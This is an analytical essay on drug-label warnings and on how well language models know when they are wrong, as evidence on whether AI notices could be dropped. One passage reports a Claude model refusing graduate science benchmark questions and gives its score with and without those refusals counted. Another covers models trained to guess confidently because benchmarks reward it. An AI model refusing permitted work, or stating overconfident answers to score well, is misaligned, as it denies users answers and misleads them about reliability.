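Among smokers with no psychiatric diagnosis, those on placebo had the most side effects. This is reassuring about varenicline. It also shows how easily case reports could have misled the FDA, because about one in 25 of these smokers had a significant psychiatric problem while taking only a placebo.

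The result for people with a psychiatric diagnosis was less clear. Side effects were 2.7 percentage points more common with varenicline than with placebo. Each group had about 1,000 people, so a rough calculation gives a 95 percent interval of about zero to 5.4 points. The drug may have caused anywhere from no extra side effects in these patients to one for every 19 who took it.

The FDA removed the box anyway, in December 2016. It said that the risk was "lower than previously suspected" but still present, especially in people with a history of mental illness, and weighed that risk against the benefit. Among patients with a psychiatric diagnosis, 18 percent of those on varenicline stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, compared with 8 percent of those on placebo. For every 1,000 such patients, about 100 more stopped smoking on varenicline than on placebo, and about 27 more had a psychiatric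 side effect. Most of the side effects were temporary and did not lead to a hospital stay.

In September 2016, 10 of the 19 outside advisers on the FDA's panel voted to remove the boxed warning. Nearly half did not support removal, even with the results of an 8,000-person trial. Some of that disagreement was probably about values, since the trial could measure both the side effects and how many people quit smoking, but not how many side effects were worth accepting to help more people quit.

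Patients still received a guide to the risks with every prescription, and the FDA added the trial's results to the ordinary warnings on both labels. The FDA removed the part of Zyban's boxed warning about quitting smoking. It kept the part about suicidal thoughts, which appears on every antidepressant, because Zyban's active ingredient, bupropion, is also used to treat depression.

### Asthma inhalers and the non-inferiority margin

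Many people with asthma use an inhaler that combines a steroid, which reduces inflammation in the lungs, with a long-acting beta agonist (LABA), which keeps the muscles around the airways relaxed. LABAs came under suspicion after a trial called SMART, in which about 26,000 patients added either the LABA salmeterol or a placebo to their usual treatment. Thirteen patients on salmeterol died of asthma, compared with three on placebo. Many of the patients were not using a steroid, so the trial did not show whether the danger remained when both drugs were in the same inhaler. The combination inhalers still carried a boxed warning about asthma deaths.

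In 2011 the FDA ordered the manufacturers to find out. No trial can prove two treatments equally safe, because the margin of error always leaves open the possibility of a slightly higher risk. The FDA therefore used a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest increase in risk that would still be acceptable, set before the trial. A treatment passes if the whole confidence interval for its extra risk lies below the margin. Ibrahim and colleagues' threshold for chatbot banners was similar, except that it marked the smallest benefit worth having.

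The trials counted serious asthma-related events, meaning hospital admissions, breathing tube insertions and deaths. They compared the groups using a hazard ratio, which is the rate of events with the combination inhaler divided by the rate with the steroid alone. The FDA (2017) reported that the three trials in people aged 12 and over were designed to rule out a ratio of 2.0, and the trial in younger children to rule out a ratio of 2.7. The four trials involved 41,297 patients, who took their inhalers for six months.

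| | Combination: patients with an event | Steroid alone: patients with an event | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 12 and over, three trials pooled | 116 of 17,537 | 105 of 17,552 | 1.10 (0.85 to 1.44) |
| Aged 4 to 11, one trial | 27 of 3,107 | 21 of 3,101 | 1.29 (0.73 to 2.27) |

All four trials passed, but the children's trial passed only because its margin was wider. Its interval reaches 2.27, so it would have failed with the margin of 2.0 used in the other trials. Because the same data can pass or fail depending on the margin, researchers have to fix the margin before they see any results.

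A margin of 2.0 sounds alarmingly generous, since a trial could pass while leaving open the possibility that the inhaler nearly doubled the risk. The FDA acknowledged that the trials "were not designed to show that there is no increase in risk." The reason for accepting such a wide margin becomes clearer from the number of events that a trial needs. A standard approximation, for a margin M and two groups of equal size, is:

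events needed ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln M)²

Here ln is the natural logarithm, 1.96 comes from the 95 percent interval, and 1.28 gives the trial a 90 percent chance of passing if the two treatments are equally safe. A margin of 2.0 requires about 87 events. A margin of 1.2, which would rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, requires about 1,260. Only about 6 in 1,000 of the older patients had an event in six months, so a trial with a margin of 1.2 would have needed about 200,000 people.

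A relative margin also means little without the underlying rate. Doubling the risk of a serious event adds 6 events per 1,000 patients if the underlying rate is 6 in 1,000, but 60 if it is 60 in 1,000. The pooled result of the three trials was more reassuring than the margin required, because the top of its interval, 1.44, corresponds to fewer than three extra events per 1,000 patients. Anyone setting a margin for an AI notice would also have to choose between relative and absolute risk.

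The evidence was weakest on deaths, the outcome the boxed warning described. Nearly all the events in the trials were hospital admissions. Among the older patients, two people died of asthma on the combination and none on the steroid alone, which is too few to support a conclusion. The FDA in effect used admissions as a stand-in for deaths. That is reasonable, since a severe attack can lead to either, but it remains an assumption, and testing it directly would have taken a far larger trial.

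The FDA also had evidence that the combination had some benefit. In the three trials of older patients, it reduced the rate of asthma attacks by 11 to 21 percent compared with the steroid alone. The children's trial also found a lower rate, but its confidence interval narrowly included no effect.

The four trials allowed the FDA to remove the boxed warning in December 2017 from every inhaler that combined a long-acting beta agonist (LABA) with a steroid. This included Breo Ellipta, although none of the trials tested its LABA, vilanterol, so the FDA relied on the product's similarity to the others. Medicines that contain only a LABA kept the boxed warning because using one for asthma without a steroid is still associated with a higher risk of death. The combination inhalers kept an ordinary warning about that risk.

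### Menopausal hormones and the same trials read again

The FDA based its latest removals on a different kind of evidence. On 10 November 2025 it announced that it was asking companies to remove most of the boxed warning from hormone treatments for menopause. These treatments contain estrogen, a progestogen, or both, and relieve symptoms such as hot flashes. Systemic products, such as pills and patches, send hormones throughout the body, while vaginal creams and tablets act mainly where women apply them.

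The box dated from the Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a set of large randomized trials that began in the 1990s. Researchers stopped the trial of combined hormones in 2002 after finding more breast cancer, and the trial of estrogen alone in 2004 after finding more strokes and no protection against heart disease. Two related studies of women aged 65 to 79 found more cases of probable dementia. The FDA began changing the labels in 2003, and the box eventually covered all these dangers.

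The FDA (2025) explained its decision by arguing that the trials had studied women of the wrong age. Participants were 63 on average, while women usually start treatment for hot flashes between 45 and 55, when heart disease and dementia are much rarer. *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025) describes a new analysis of the WHI data, which was published two months before the announcement. The analysis found no increase in heart problems among women in their fifties who took estrogen-based drugs, but a clear increase among those in their seventies. The data for women in their sixties were unclear.

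The FDA therefore had a new reading of old trials, but no new trial like those for varenicline and the inhalers. The WHI researchers took no position on the boxed warning, but they pointed out that no similarly large randomized trial had since changed the balance of risks and benefits for hormone pills (WHI, 2025). They also objected to the idea that their results revealed little about younger women. In an earlier reply to the FDA's experts, they noted that the WHI had randomized 8,833 women in their fifties, which made it the largest study of hormone therapy in that age group (WHI, 2025).

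Breast cancer is the hardest part of the dispute. In *Updated Labeling for Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, Makary, Nguyen and colleagues set out the case for the FDA, which Makary headed. They estimated one additional nonfatal diagnosis a year for every 1,000 women treated, blamed the increase on a progestogen no longer in common use, and wrote that clinical trials had never found an increase in breast cancer deaths. Jacques Rossouw disagreed in a commentary on the WHI website, writing that the risk from combined hormones was similar at all ages and grew with longer use, and that the increase in deaths reached statistical significance at 11 years. Makary and colleagues cite Rossouw's analysis to show that the treatment did not significantly affect heart disease in younger women. He accepts that finding, but it does not resolve the disagreement about breast cancer.

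Officials also claimed large benefits. *FDA Initiates Removal of Black Box Warnings*, a fact sheet from the FDA's parent department, HHS, linked hormone therapy to a 50 percent reduction in heart attack risk and a 35 percent lower risk of Alzheimer's disease. The Alzheimer's figure comes from a study published in 1996, before the WHI trials reported their results. Rossouw objected that such studies are misleading because women who choose hormones and stay on them tend to be healthier to begin with. The WHI ran its trials to test such claims and found no protection against heart attacks or dementia.

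A new reading of old evidence can still justify removing a warning, particularly if the warning went beyond that evidence. The WHI tested only pills, yet the boxed warning also appeared on vaginal estrogen, which delivers a lower dose. According to AJMC (2025), the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists had long wanted the box removed from low-dose vaginal products. The case for removing it from those products is strong. The case for removing the breast cancer warning from combined pills is much weaker, because a large trial found the danger and FDA officials could only argue that newer formulations are different.

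The FDA nevertheless requested the change for every menopausal hormone product. It asked companies to remove the warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the box, along with the advice to use the lowest effective dose for the shortest time. Under this plan, only systemic products that contain estrogen alone keep a box. Estrogen can cause cancer in the lining of the uterus if a woman who still has her uterus takes it without a progestogen. Systemic products keep their warnings about heart disease and breast cancer lower on the label.

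The FDA also asked companies to remove the dementia warning from the label altogether. Makary and colleagues had written that "all of the underlying adverse event information" would stay in the package insert, which seems to conflict with the FDA's list of changes. The FDA's reason for the removal was that the women in the dementia studies were much older than those who usually start treatment. That is a better reason to limit the warning to women over 65 than to remove it.

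### How the FDA took advice

The FDA had twice consulted its advisory committees about the varenicline warning, but for the hormone warning it held what it called an expert panel in July 2025 and then invited public comments. Perrone reports that Makary invited a dozen doctors and researchers who overwhelmingly supported hormone treatment, many of whom consulted for drug companies or prescribed the drugs. Asked why he had not used a formal committee, Makary called such meetings "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive."

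Zeldes and Steinbrook (2026) attacked the FDA's decision in *Outrage of the Month*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen. They quoted the nine living former members of the board that had monitored safety in the WHI trials, who wrote that "no panelist expressed an opposing view." They also noted that, as of late February 2026, the FDA did not appear to have published the literature review it said it had relied on. They were open to targeted updates that reflected recent evidence, so their objection was to how much the FDA removed and how it decided.

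JoAnn Manson of Harvard Medical School, one of the experts whose work led to the original warning, told Perrone that the evidence for overall health benefits was less conclusive than Makary had made it sound. But she welcomed the removal because the box was "one size fits all" and frightened everyone, even though the risks depended on a woman's age and health.

The FDA approved new label text for six products on 12 February 2026, according to Urology Times (2026). FDA officials said that 29 companies had proposed changes at the agency's request. On 30 October the agency approved new text for three more products, all estrogen patches, bringing the total to nine. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the FDA again did not convene an advisory committee, and that officials told a press briefing they could provide the supporting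 evidence later.

An advisory committee might have reached the same conclusion, but the varenicline panel split 10 to 9 over better evidence than this. If a panel heard no dissent, that reflects who was invited more than how strong the case was.

### Saccharin and a label that stayed true

In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumors in rats fed a diet heavy in saccharin. US law prohibited food additives that caused cancer in animals at any dose, so the FDA proposed a ban. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, and dieters and people with diabetes protested. Congress blocked the ban later that year and instead required a label warning that the product might be hazardous to health and contained saccharin, which "has been determined to cause cancer in laboratory animals."

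Researchers later found that large doses of sodium saccharin altered the rats' urine, which is naturally rich in protein and calcium phosphate, so that tiny crystals formed in it. The crystals damaged the bladder lining, which kept growing back, and cells that divide constantly are more likely to turn cancerous. Human urine has a different composition and does not react this way. Studies of people who used saccharin also found no clear link with bladder cancer.

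In 2000 the National Toxicology Program, a US government body that evaluates chemicals, took saccharin off its list of substances expected to cause cancer in humans. Congress repealed the warning label requirement that December.

The saccharin warning about cancer in laboratory animals was as accurate in 2000 as it had been in 1977, since saccharin did cause cancer in rats. It had to be removed because shoppers would naturally think it described their own cancer risk. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" can also be true and still mislead. It will remain true even if the assistant is wrong only once in a million answers, so its literal truth is no reason to keep it.

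### When the warning does the harm

Supporters of removing the boxed warning on hormone therapy thought it exaggerated the danger and was hurting women. Steven Fleischman, president of the obstetricians' college, told Perrone that he could spend 30 minutes counseling a patient about the treatment, only for her to see the warning when she filled the prescription and "just get scared."

The FDA's figures are consistent with this. About 41 million American women were between 45 and 64 in 2020, and a survey suggests that about a third of women around that age have moderate or severe hot flashes. Only about 2 million received a prescription for systemic hormones. These figures don't show how much of the gap the boxed warning caused, since some women have conditions that rule out hormones and others prefer not to take them.

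The timing is also weak evidence that the boxed warnings reduced the use of hormone therapy. An HHS press release, "HHS Advances Women's Health", said that use plummeted when the FDA applied the warnings, but prescriptions were already falling after the WHI published its first results in 2002, before the FDA had begun to change the labels. Frightening headlines about breast cancer would presumably have put many women off even without a boxed warning.

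The same problem arises in reverse now that the box is being removed. Urology Times (2026) reported that in September 2026 the FDA partly attributed rising demand for estrogen patches to the recent label changes. By October manufacturers were making twice as many patches as a year earlier, and some patients still could not find them. But the health secretary and the head of the FDA promoted the treatment at a press conference alongside the label changes, so the publicity may have increased demand more than removing the box did. More prescriptions are also not necessarily a benefit, because hormones help women with severe hot flashes but could harm women who take them hoping to prevent dementia.

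The warning on antidepressants is the best-studied example of one that may have done harm. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 short trials in children and adolescents. It found suicidal thoughts or behavior in about 4 percent of those taking the drugs and 2 percent of those taking a placebo. No participants died by suicide. The FDA required a boxed warning, which it extended to young adults in 2007.

Doctors and parents then had to weigh a small risk from treatment against the risk of leaving depression untreated. In a 2014 BMJ study, Lu and colleagues examined records from 11 US health plans. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was lower than the earlier trend predicted by about 31 percent among adolescents, 24 percent among young adults, and 14 percent among older adults, whom the warnings did not cover. Over the same period, poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about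 22 percent among adolescents. Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that more adolescents were attempting suicide, although deaths by suicide did not change.

Catherine Barber and colleagues at Harvard disputed that interpretation. They argued that poisonings with psychiatric drugs are a poor measure of suicide attempts, because they include accidents and miss attempts by other means, and that other data on self-harm did not show the same rise. In a 2024 Health Affairs review of the stronger studies, Soumerai and colleagues concluded that the warnings had reduced care for depression and led to more suicides. They wanted the FDA to replace the boxed warning with a routine one.

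The fall in treatment is much better established than the rise in suicide attempts. Several studies found that prescriptions dropped soon after the warnings. Whether the drop led to more attempts depends on whether the young people who went without treatment would have benefited from it, which prescription records cannot show. These studies also have the same weakness as the claims about hormones, because the warnings coincided with heavy news coverage. Google ran a randomized experiment with Chrome's company names, but no one randomly assigned doctors to see the drug label with or without the box.

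The decline among older adults is another reason to be cautious about broad warnings. The boxed warning was at first about children and adolescents, but people outside that group also seem to have become more wary of the drugs. A warning can affect decisions beyond the risk it describes, and broader wording may discourage more good treatment.

### Removing a warning that people heed

The arguments over all these warnings were about how large the danger was. The FDA decided that varenicline was safer than it had feared and that combination inhalers did not share the known danger of LABAs used alone. Congress dropped the saccharin label after scientists concluded that the rats' tumors did not predict cancer in people. With hormones, officials argued that the boxed warning overstated the risk for most of the women who read it. Nobody defended removal by saying that doctors and patients were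 ignoring the warning, and Fleischman complained that his patients took it too seriously.

A company that wants to drop an AI notice because nobody reads it therefore cannot cite these cases as precedents. It could cite them if it argued that its assistant had become so reliable that the notice overstates the danger, but it would need evidence about the remaining errors and the harm they do. Researchers in a drug trial can count a specific event, such as a hospital admission for asthma, but "mistakes" covers everything from a misspelled name to a fatal dose, so the total could fall while the most serious mistakes became more common.

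The two arguments for removing an AI notice, that users ignore it and that it puts them off correct answers, also work against each other. Removing a drug's boxed warning can do a lot of good if the warning was frightening people away from a treatment they needed. But if users ignore an AI notice, it isn't putting them off correct answers, so removing it would do little beyond tidying the screen. If the notice does put users off correct answers, removing it could help them, but they are then paying attention to it, so it may also be protecting them from wrong ones.

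## How well language models know when they are wrong

A company that wants to replace its standing notice with marks on doubtful answers needs a way to identify those answers. Researchers can get a confidence score for each answer from a language model, but the scores vary greatly in quality. A score that looks excellent on one measure can be useless for choosing which answers to check.

### Calibration and discrimination

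Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence. Discrimination is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and attaches one of three confidence levels to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
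|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 46 | 92% |
| 85% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The assistant gets 80 answers right and is somewhat overconfident at every level. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |confidence − share right|

Here that is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 5 percentage points.

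The Brier score averages (p − y)² over individual answers, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 95 percent confidence adds only 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. Lower scores are better, and this assistant's is 0.138.

A second assistant also gets 80 of the 100 right but gives 80 percent confidence to every answer. Its ECE is zero, so it is perfectly calibrated. But someone with time to check 20 answers would have to pick them at random, and would find about four of the 20 errors. With the first assistant, the same person could check the 20 answers marked 60 percent and find ten errors. The Brier score reflects this difference, since the second assistant's score is worse, at 0.16.

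The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The first assistant scores 0.74 and the second 0.5.

Real models are mostly close to the first assistant. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUROC values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25 percent of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. That share is still about 28 percent at an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls below 5 percent only at 0.95 or higher,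 which no method they found had reached on such questions.

The same arithmetic applies if a company marks doubtful answers instead of withholding them. To make the unmarked answers 95 percent reliable, it would have to put a warning on more than half of the correct answers. The imaginary checking system in the section on Chrome, whose warnings were mostly false alarms, has an AUROC of about 0.88, slightly better than the published range.

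### Where the scores come from

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B serves as a confidence score for answer B. Token probabilities are harder to interpret in ordinary prose, because the model may split its probability between "in 1912" and "it was 1912," which mean the same thing. Outside researchers often cannot see these probabilities because companies restrict access to them.

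Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage takes little effort and works with every assistant. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the reply, and it may partly reflect how the user phrased the request. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all the percentages from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100.

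Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. Disagreement is a good sign that the model is guessing. Semantic entropy, a refinement of this method, groups answers by meaning before comparing them. Yona and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for it across 30 combinations of model and task.

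Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple form of this in a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44 percent of questions to 14 percent, and its right answers fell from 49 to 42 percent. The method therefore caught about two thirds of the errors and lost about one in seven right answers, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.77. It also multiplied the computation needed, and it cannot catch an error that the model makes every time.

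Finally, researchers can train an estimator, either another model or a small addition to the original one, to predict whether an answer is correct, using many answers that people or software have already graded. The estimator can then score new answers quickly. However, it may learn which questions are usually hard instead of which ones this particular model gets right, so its scores can become less accurate when the questions or the model change.

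### How preference training made models overconfident

In 2017, before today's chatbots, Guo and colleagues described overconfidence in neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They showed that they could remove much of it by dividing a network's raw scores by a single number, called the temperature.

Large language models looked better at first. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability the model gave to "true" as a confidence score. They found that these scores helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The match was much worse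 after the later stages.

Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce calibration. If raising or lowering a whole group of probabilities would improve the model's predictions of its training text, training will usually make that change. Training on human preferences instead adjusts the model to produce more of the kind of replies people prefer when they compare them, which may well include replies that sound sure.

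Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured the effect in four related families of small open models, whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. On multiple-choice questions, average confidence minus accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points after preference training. The study compared successive versions and was not a controlled experiment, but its finding fits the GPT-4 result.

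A company can correct a model's calibration after training. If answers with a confidence score of 60 percent are right half the time, it can relabel that score as 50 percent. Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting a single temperature setting corrected much of the miscalibration in their preference-trained models. But relabeling leaves the answers in the same order, so it doesn't help when wrong answers score as high as right ones.

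### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that companies train models to guess, mainly through the tests they use to compare them. Their argument covers both pretraining and what follows it.

Pretraining inevitably produces some errors, even if every sentence in the training data is true. A model that generates statements can also classify them, by counting a statement as valid if the model assigns it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at this classification task. Classification is easy where there are patterns to learn, as in spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays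 wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times in the training data.

Later training could in principle train a model to answer "I don't know" in these cases. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

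| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, o4-mini would score 47 points lower than the other model.

Kalai and colleagues therefore want tests to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and no answer earns 0, then an answer with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. Answering is better than abstaining only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L), which is 75 percent for a penalty of 3 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9.

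In this test, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined more questions as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

### Would better scoring be enough?

In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing accepts the mathematics but objects on commercial grounds, arguing that confidence thresholds would spoil the product because users want confident answers to any question and estimating a model's certainty takes more computing than guessing. This objection is about what companies will choose to do, and some have since released models that often decline to answer, as the figures below show.

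Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found errors that do not come from missing knowledge. They wrote short biographies that fit either of two scientists, then added one fact that ruled one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent across eight model setups, and the models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact by itself. In another example, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 meters away, even though the car must be there to be washed. Penalizing guesses would do little to prevent such errors if the model is highly confident in them.

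Moon's experiments suggest that it is much easier to get a model to decline than to get it to weigh the risk. At a stated threshold of 75 percent, adding a line that told the small open models to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 percent. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered the share by less than one point, when it should have increased it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose, even when their stated confidence implied that they should stop. The four large models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to the threshold, so size may matter. Either way, a high rate of "I don't know" is weak evidence that an assistant declines the right questions.

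Yona and colleagues think models should not have to choose between answering and declining, because they cannot separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. They propose that a model give the doubtful answer and hedge it, with wording that reflects how likely it would be to give the same answer again. This would keep the useful answers that strict withholding discards. It would still leave what they call "honest mistakes," which the model repeats consistently and with full confidence. No per-answer signal based on the model's own uncertainty can flag those errors. A standing notice covers them, but only because it applies to every answer.

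### Training a model to report its confidence

Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly. After each answer, the model gives a probability that the answer is right, and training subtracts the squared error of that probability, as used in the Brier score, from the reward. If the answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70 percent and about 0.27 for stating 95 percent. Researchers call this a proper scoring rule because stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty.

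The results so far are mixed. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, trained small additions that let open models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 9. For one model, Marin 8B, the trained estimator reached an AUROC of 0.890 on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but measuring agreement among the model's possible answers reached 0.886 without such training.

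Training a model to decline at the right moment has proved harder. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on examples with different thresholds. It did not consistently follow thresholds that were missing from its training, and it stopped declining when Moon added one line to the prompt. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance. In another attempt that Moon reviews, a separate model for each penalty worked better than a single model for all of them. In a third, training could produce a model that declined everything.

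The same assistant has to answer both pub quiz questions and questions about drug doses, and a confidence threshold that is sensible for a pub quiz is too low for a drug dose.

### Error rates in late 2026

The best maintained source of current figures is Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets zero for declining to answer. The net score runs from −100 to 100. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

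Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate," which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right. It is easy to misread because it leaves out the right answers. For two leading models, the rest can be worked out approximately from the published figures.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
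| Declined or partly right | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the leaderboard. Its error rate is 22 percent if measured over all questions, about 24 percent over the questions it clearly got right or wrong, and 69 percent over those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer right answers but also far fewer wrong ones. The questions are deliberately hard, so both models would presumably do better on everyday questions.

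A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. It could reach that figure only by almost never giving a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. A company could therefore cut its published rate sharply by making its assistant decline more questions, which would leave users with fewer answers.

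A model can be good at admitting ignorance and still add details that are not in the source when it summarizes a document. Vectara, another company, has models summarize documents and counts the summaries that contain claims the document does not support. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, compares results from this test and the Artificial Analysis test for models from the spring of 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 came second of all the models on the Artificial Analysis test, but it had a higher error rate than GPT-5.5 on Vectara's, 12 percent against 9.3.

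Benchmark scores also depend on how testers count refusals on safety grounds. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18 percent when another Claude model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures.

An error rate from one of these tests cannot by itself justify removing a notice, since a company could choose whichever definition of error rate suits it. The most relevant figure for that decision is the percentage of wrong answers among those people receive, on questions like the ones they ask, with serious errors counted separately. Because these tests treat a model as either answering or declining, they also do not show whether a confidence score attached to each answer would be accurate.

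### How accurate stated confidence is now

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, tests the confidence percentages that models state. It put 200 new multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each. Some questions required careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for something almost nobody could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

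Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25 percent confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did much better, both at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was one of Google's newest, so a company cannot assume that confidence estimates improve with each release. Larger models tended to score better than smaller ones of the same generation, so products that switch to a smaller model to save money may get less reliable confidence estimates.

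Language models can be much worse at predicting their own success on harder work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving. After the researchers removed unclear problems and those already solved, 87 remained. The model's average estimated chance of success was 61.7 percent, but it solved nine, or 10.3 percent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

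The model solved nine open problems, and its scores were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved three of the eight problems it rated between 80 and 89 percent, but only three of the 61 it rated below 70. A mathematician could have used the scores to decide which problems to start with, but could not have relied on them as probabilities.

The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it is most confident about will tend to pick those where it overestimates itself most. The model also gave its forecasts before trying the problems, whereas an assistant would rate an answer it had already produced. Still, the contrast with ConfidenceBench is a reason not to measure confidence on quiz questions and then display it next to a legal argument or a research plan.

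### New topics, long answers, tools and updates

Confidence scores can become unreliable on a new set of questions. Moon adjusted the scores of the small open models on a set of general trivia questions and used them to decide which questions the models should answer. When Moon applied the same adjustment to another set, drawn from both popular and obscure subjects, the method did worse at the 75 percent threshold than simply giving the model the option to say "I abstain." In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident about spatial puzzles and slightly underconfident about unknowable facts, so no single correction would fix both. An assistant would need separate evidence for each kind of question where it displays a score, especially in medicine and law.

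A confidence score for a long answer can refer to each claim or to the whole answer. If a biography contains 20 independent claims and each has a 98 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 67 percent. Both figures are correct, but readers can't use either to work out which claim to check. Scoring each claim separately is more useful but difficult. Yona and colleagues cite a study in which the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, was between 0.68 and 0.72 on biographies, at the low end of the range for factual questions.

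Web search makes answers more accurate. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6 percent on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2 percent on a separate set where it could search. GPT-5 scored 55.8 and 77.7 percent. But search also introduces new errors. A model may rely on a bad page or misread a good one, and its score on questions answered from memory does little to predict either mistake. Agreement between repeated answers could also mislead, because attempts that find the same wrong page will agree. In the mathematicians' case, ChatGPT had web search and software for calculations and still fell far short of its forecasts.

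To study what happens when the model itself changes, Wang and colleagues compared successive versions of open models saved during pretraining. They picked out the questions that one version answered correctly and another incorrectly. To succeed on these questions, a score has to be higher for the version that answered correctly. A score based only on how obscure the topic is would fail, because the question is the same for both versions.

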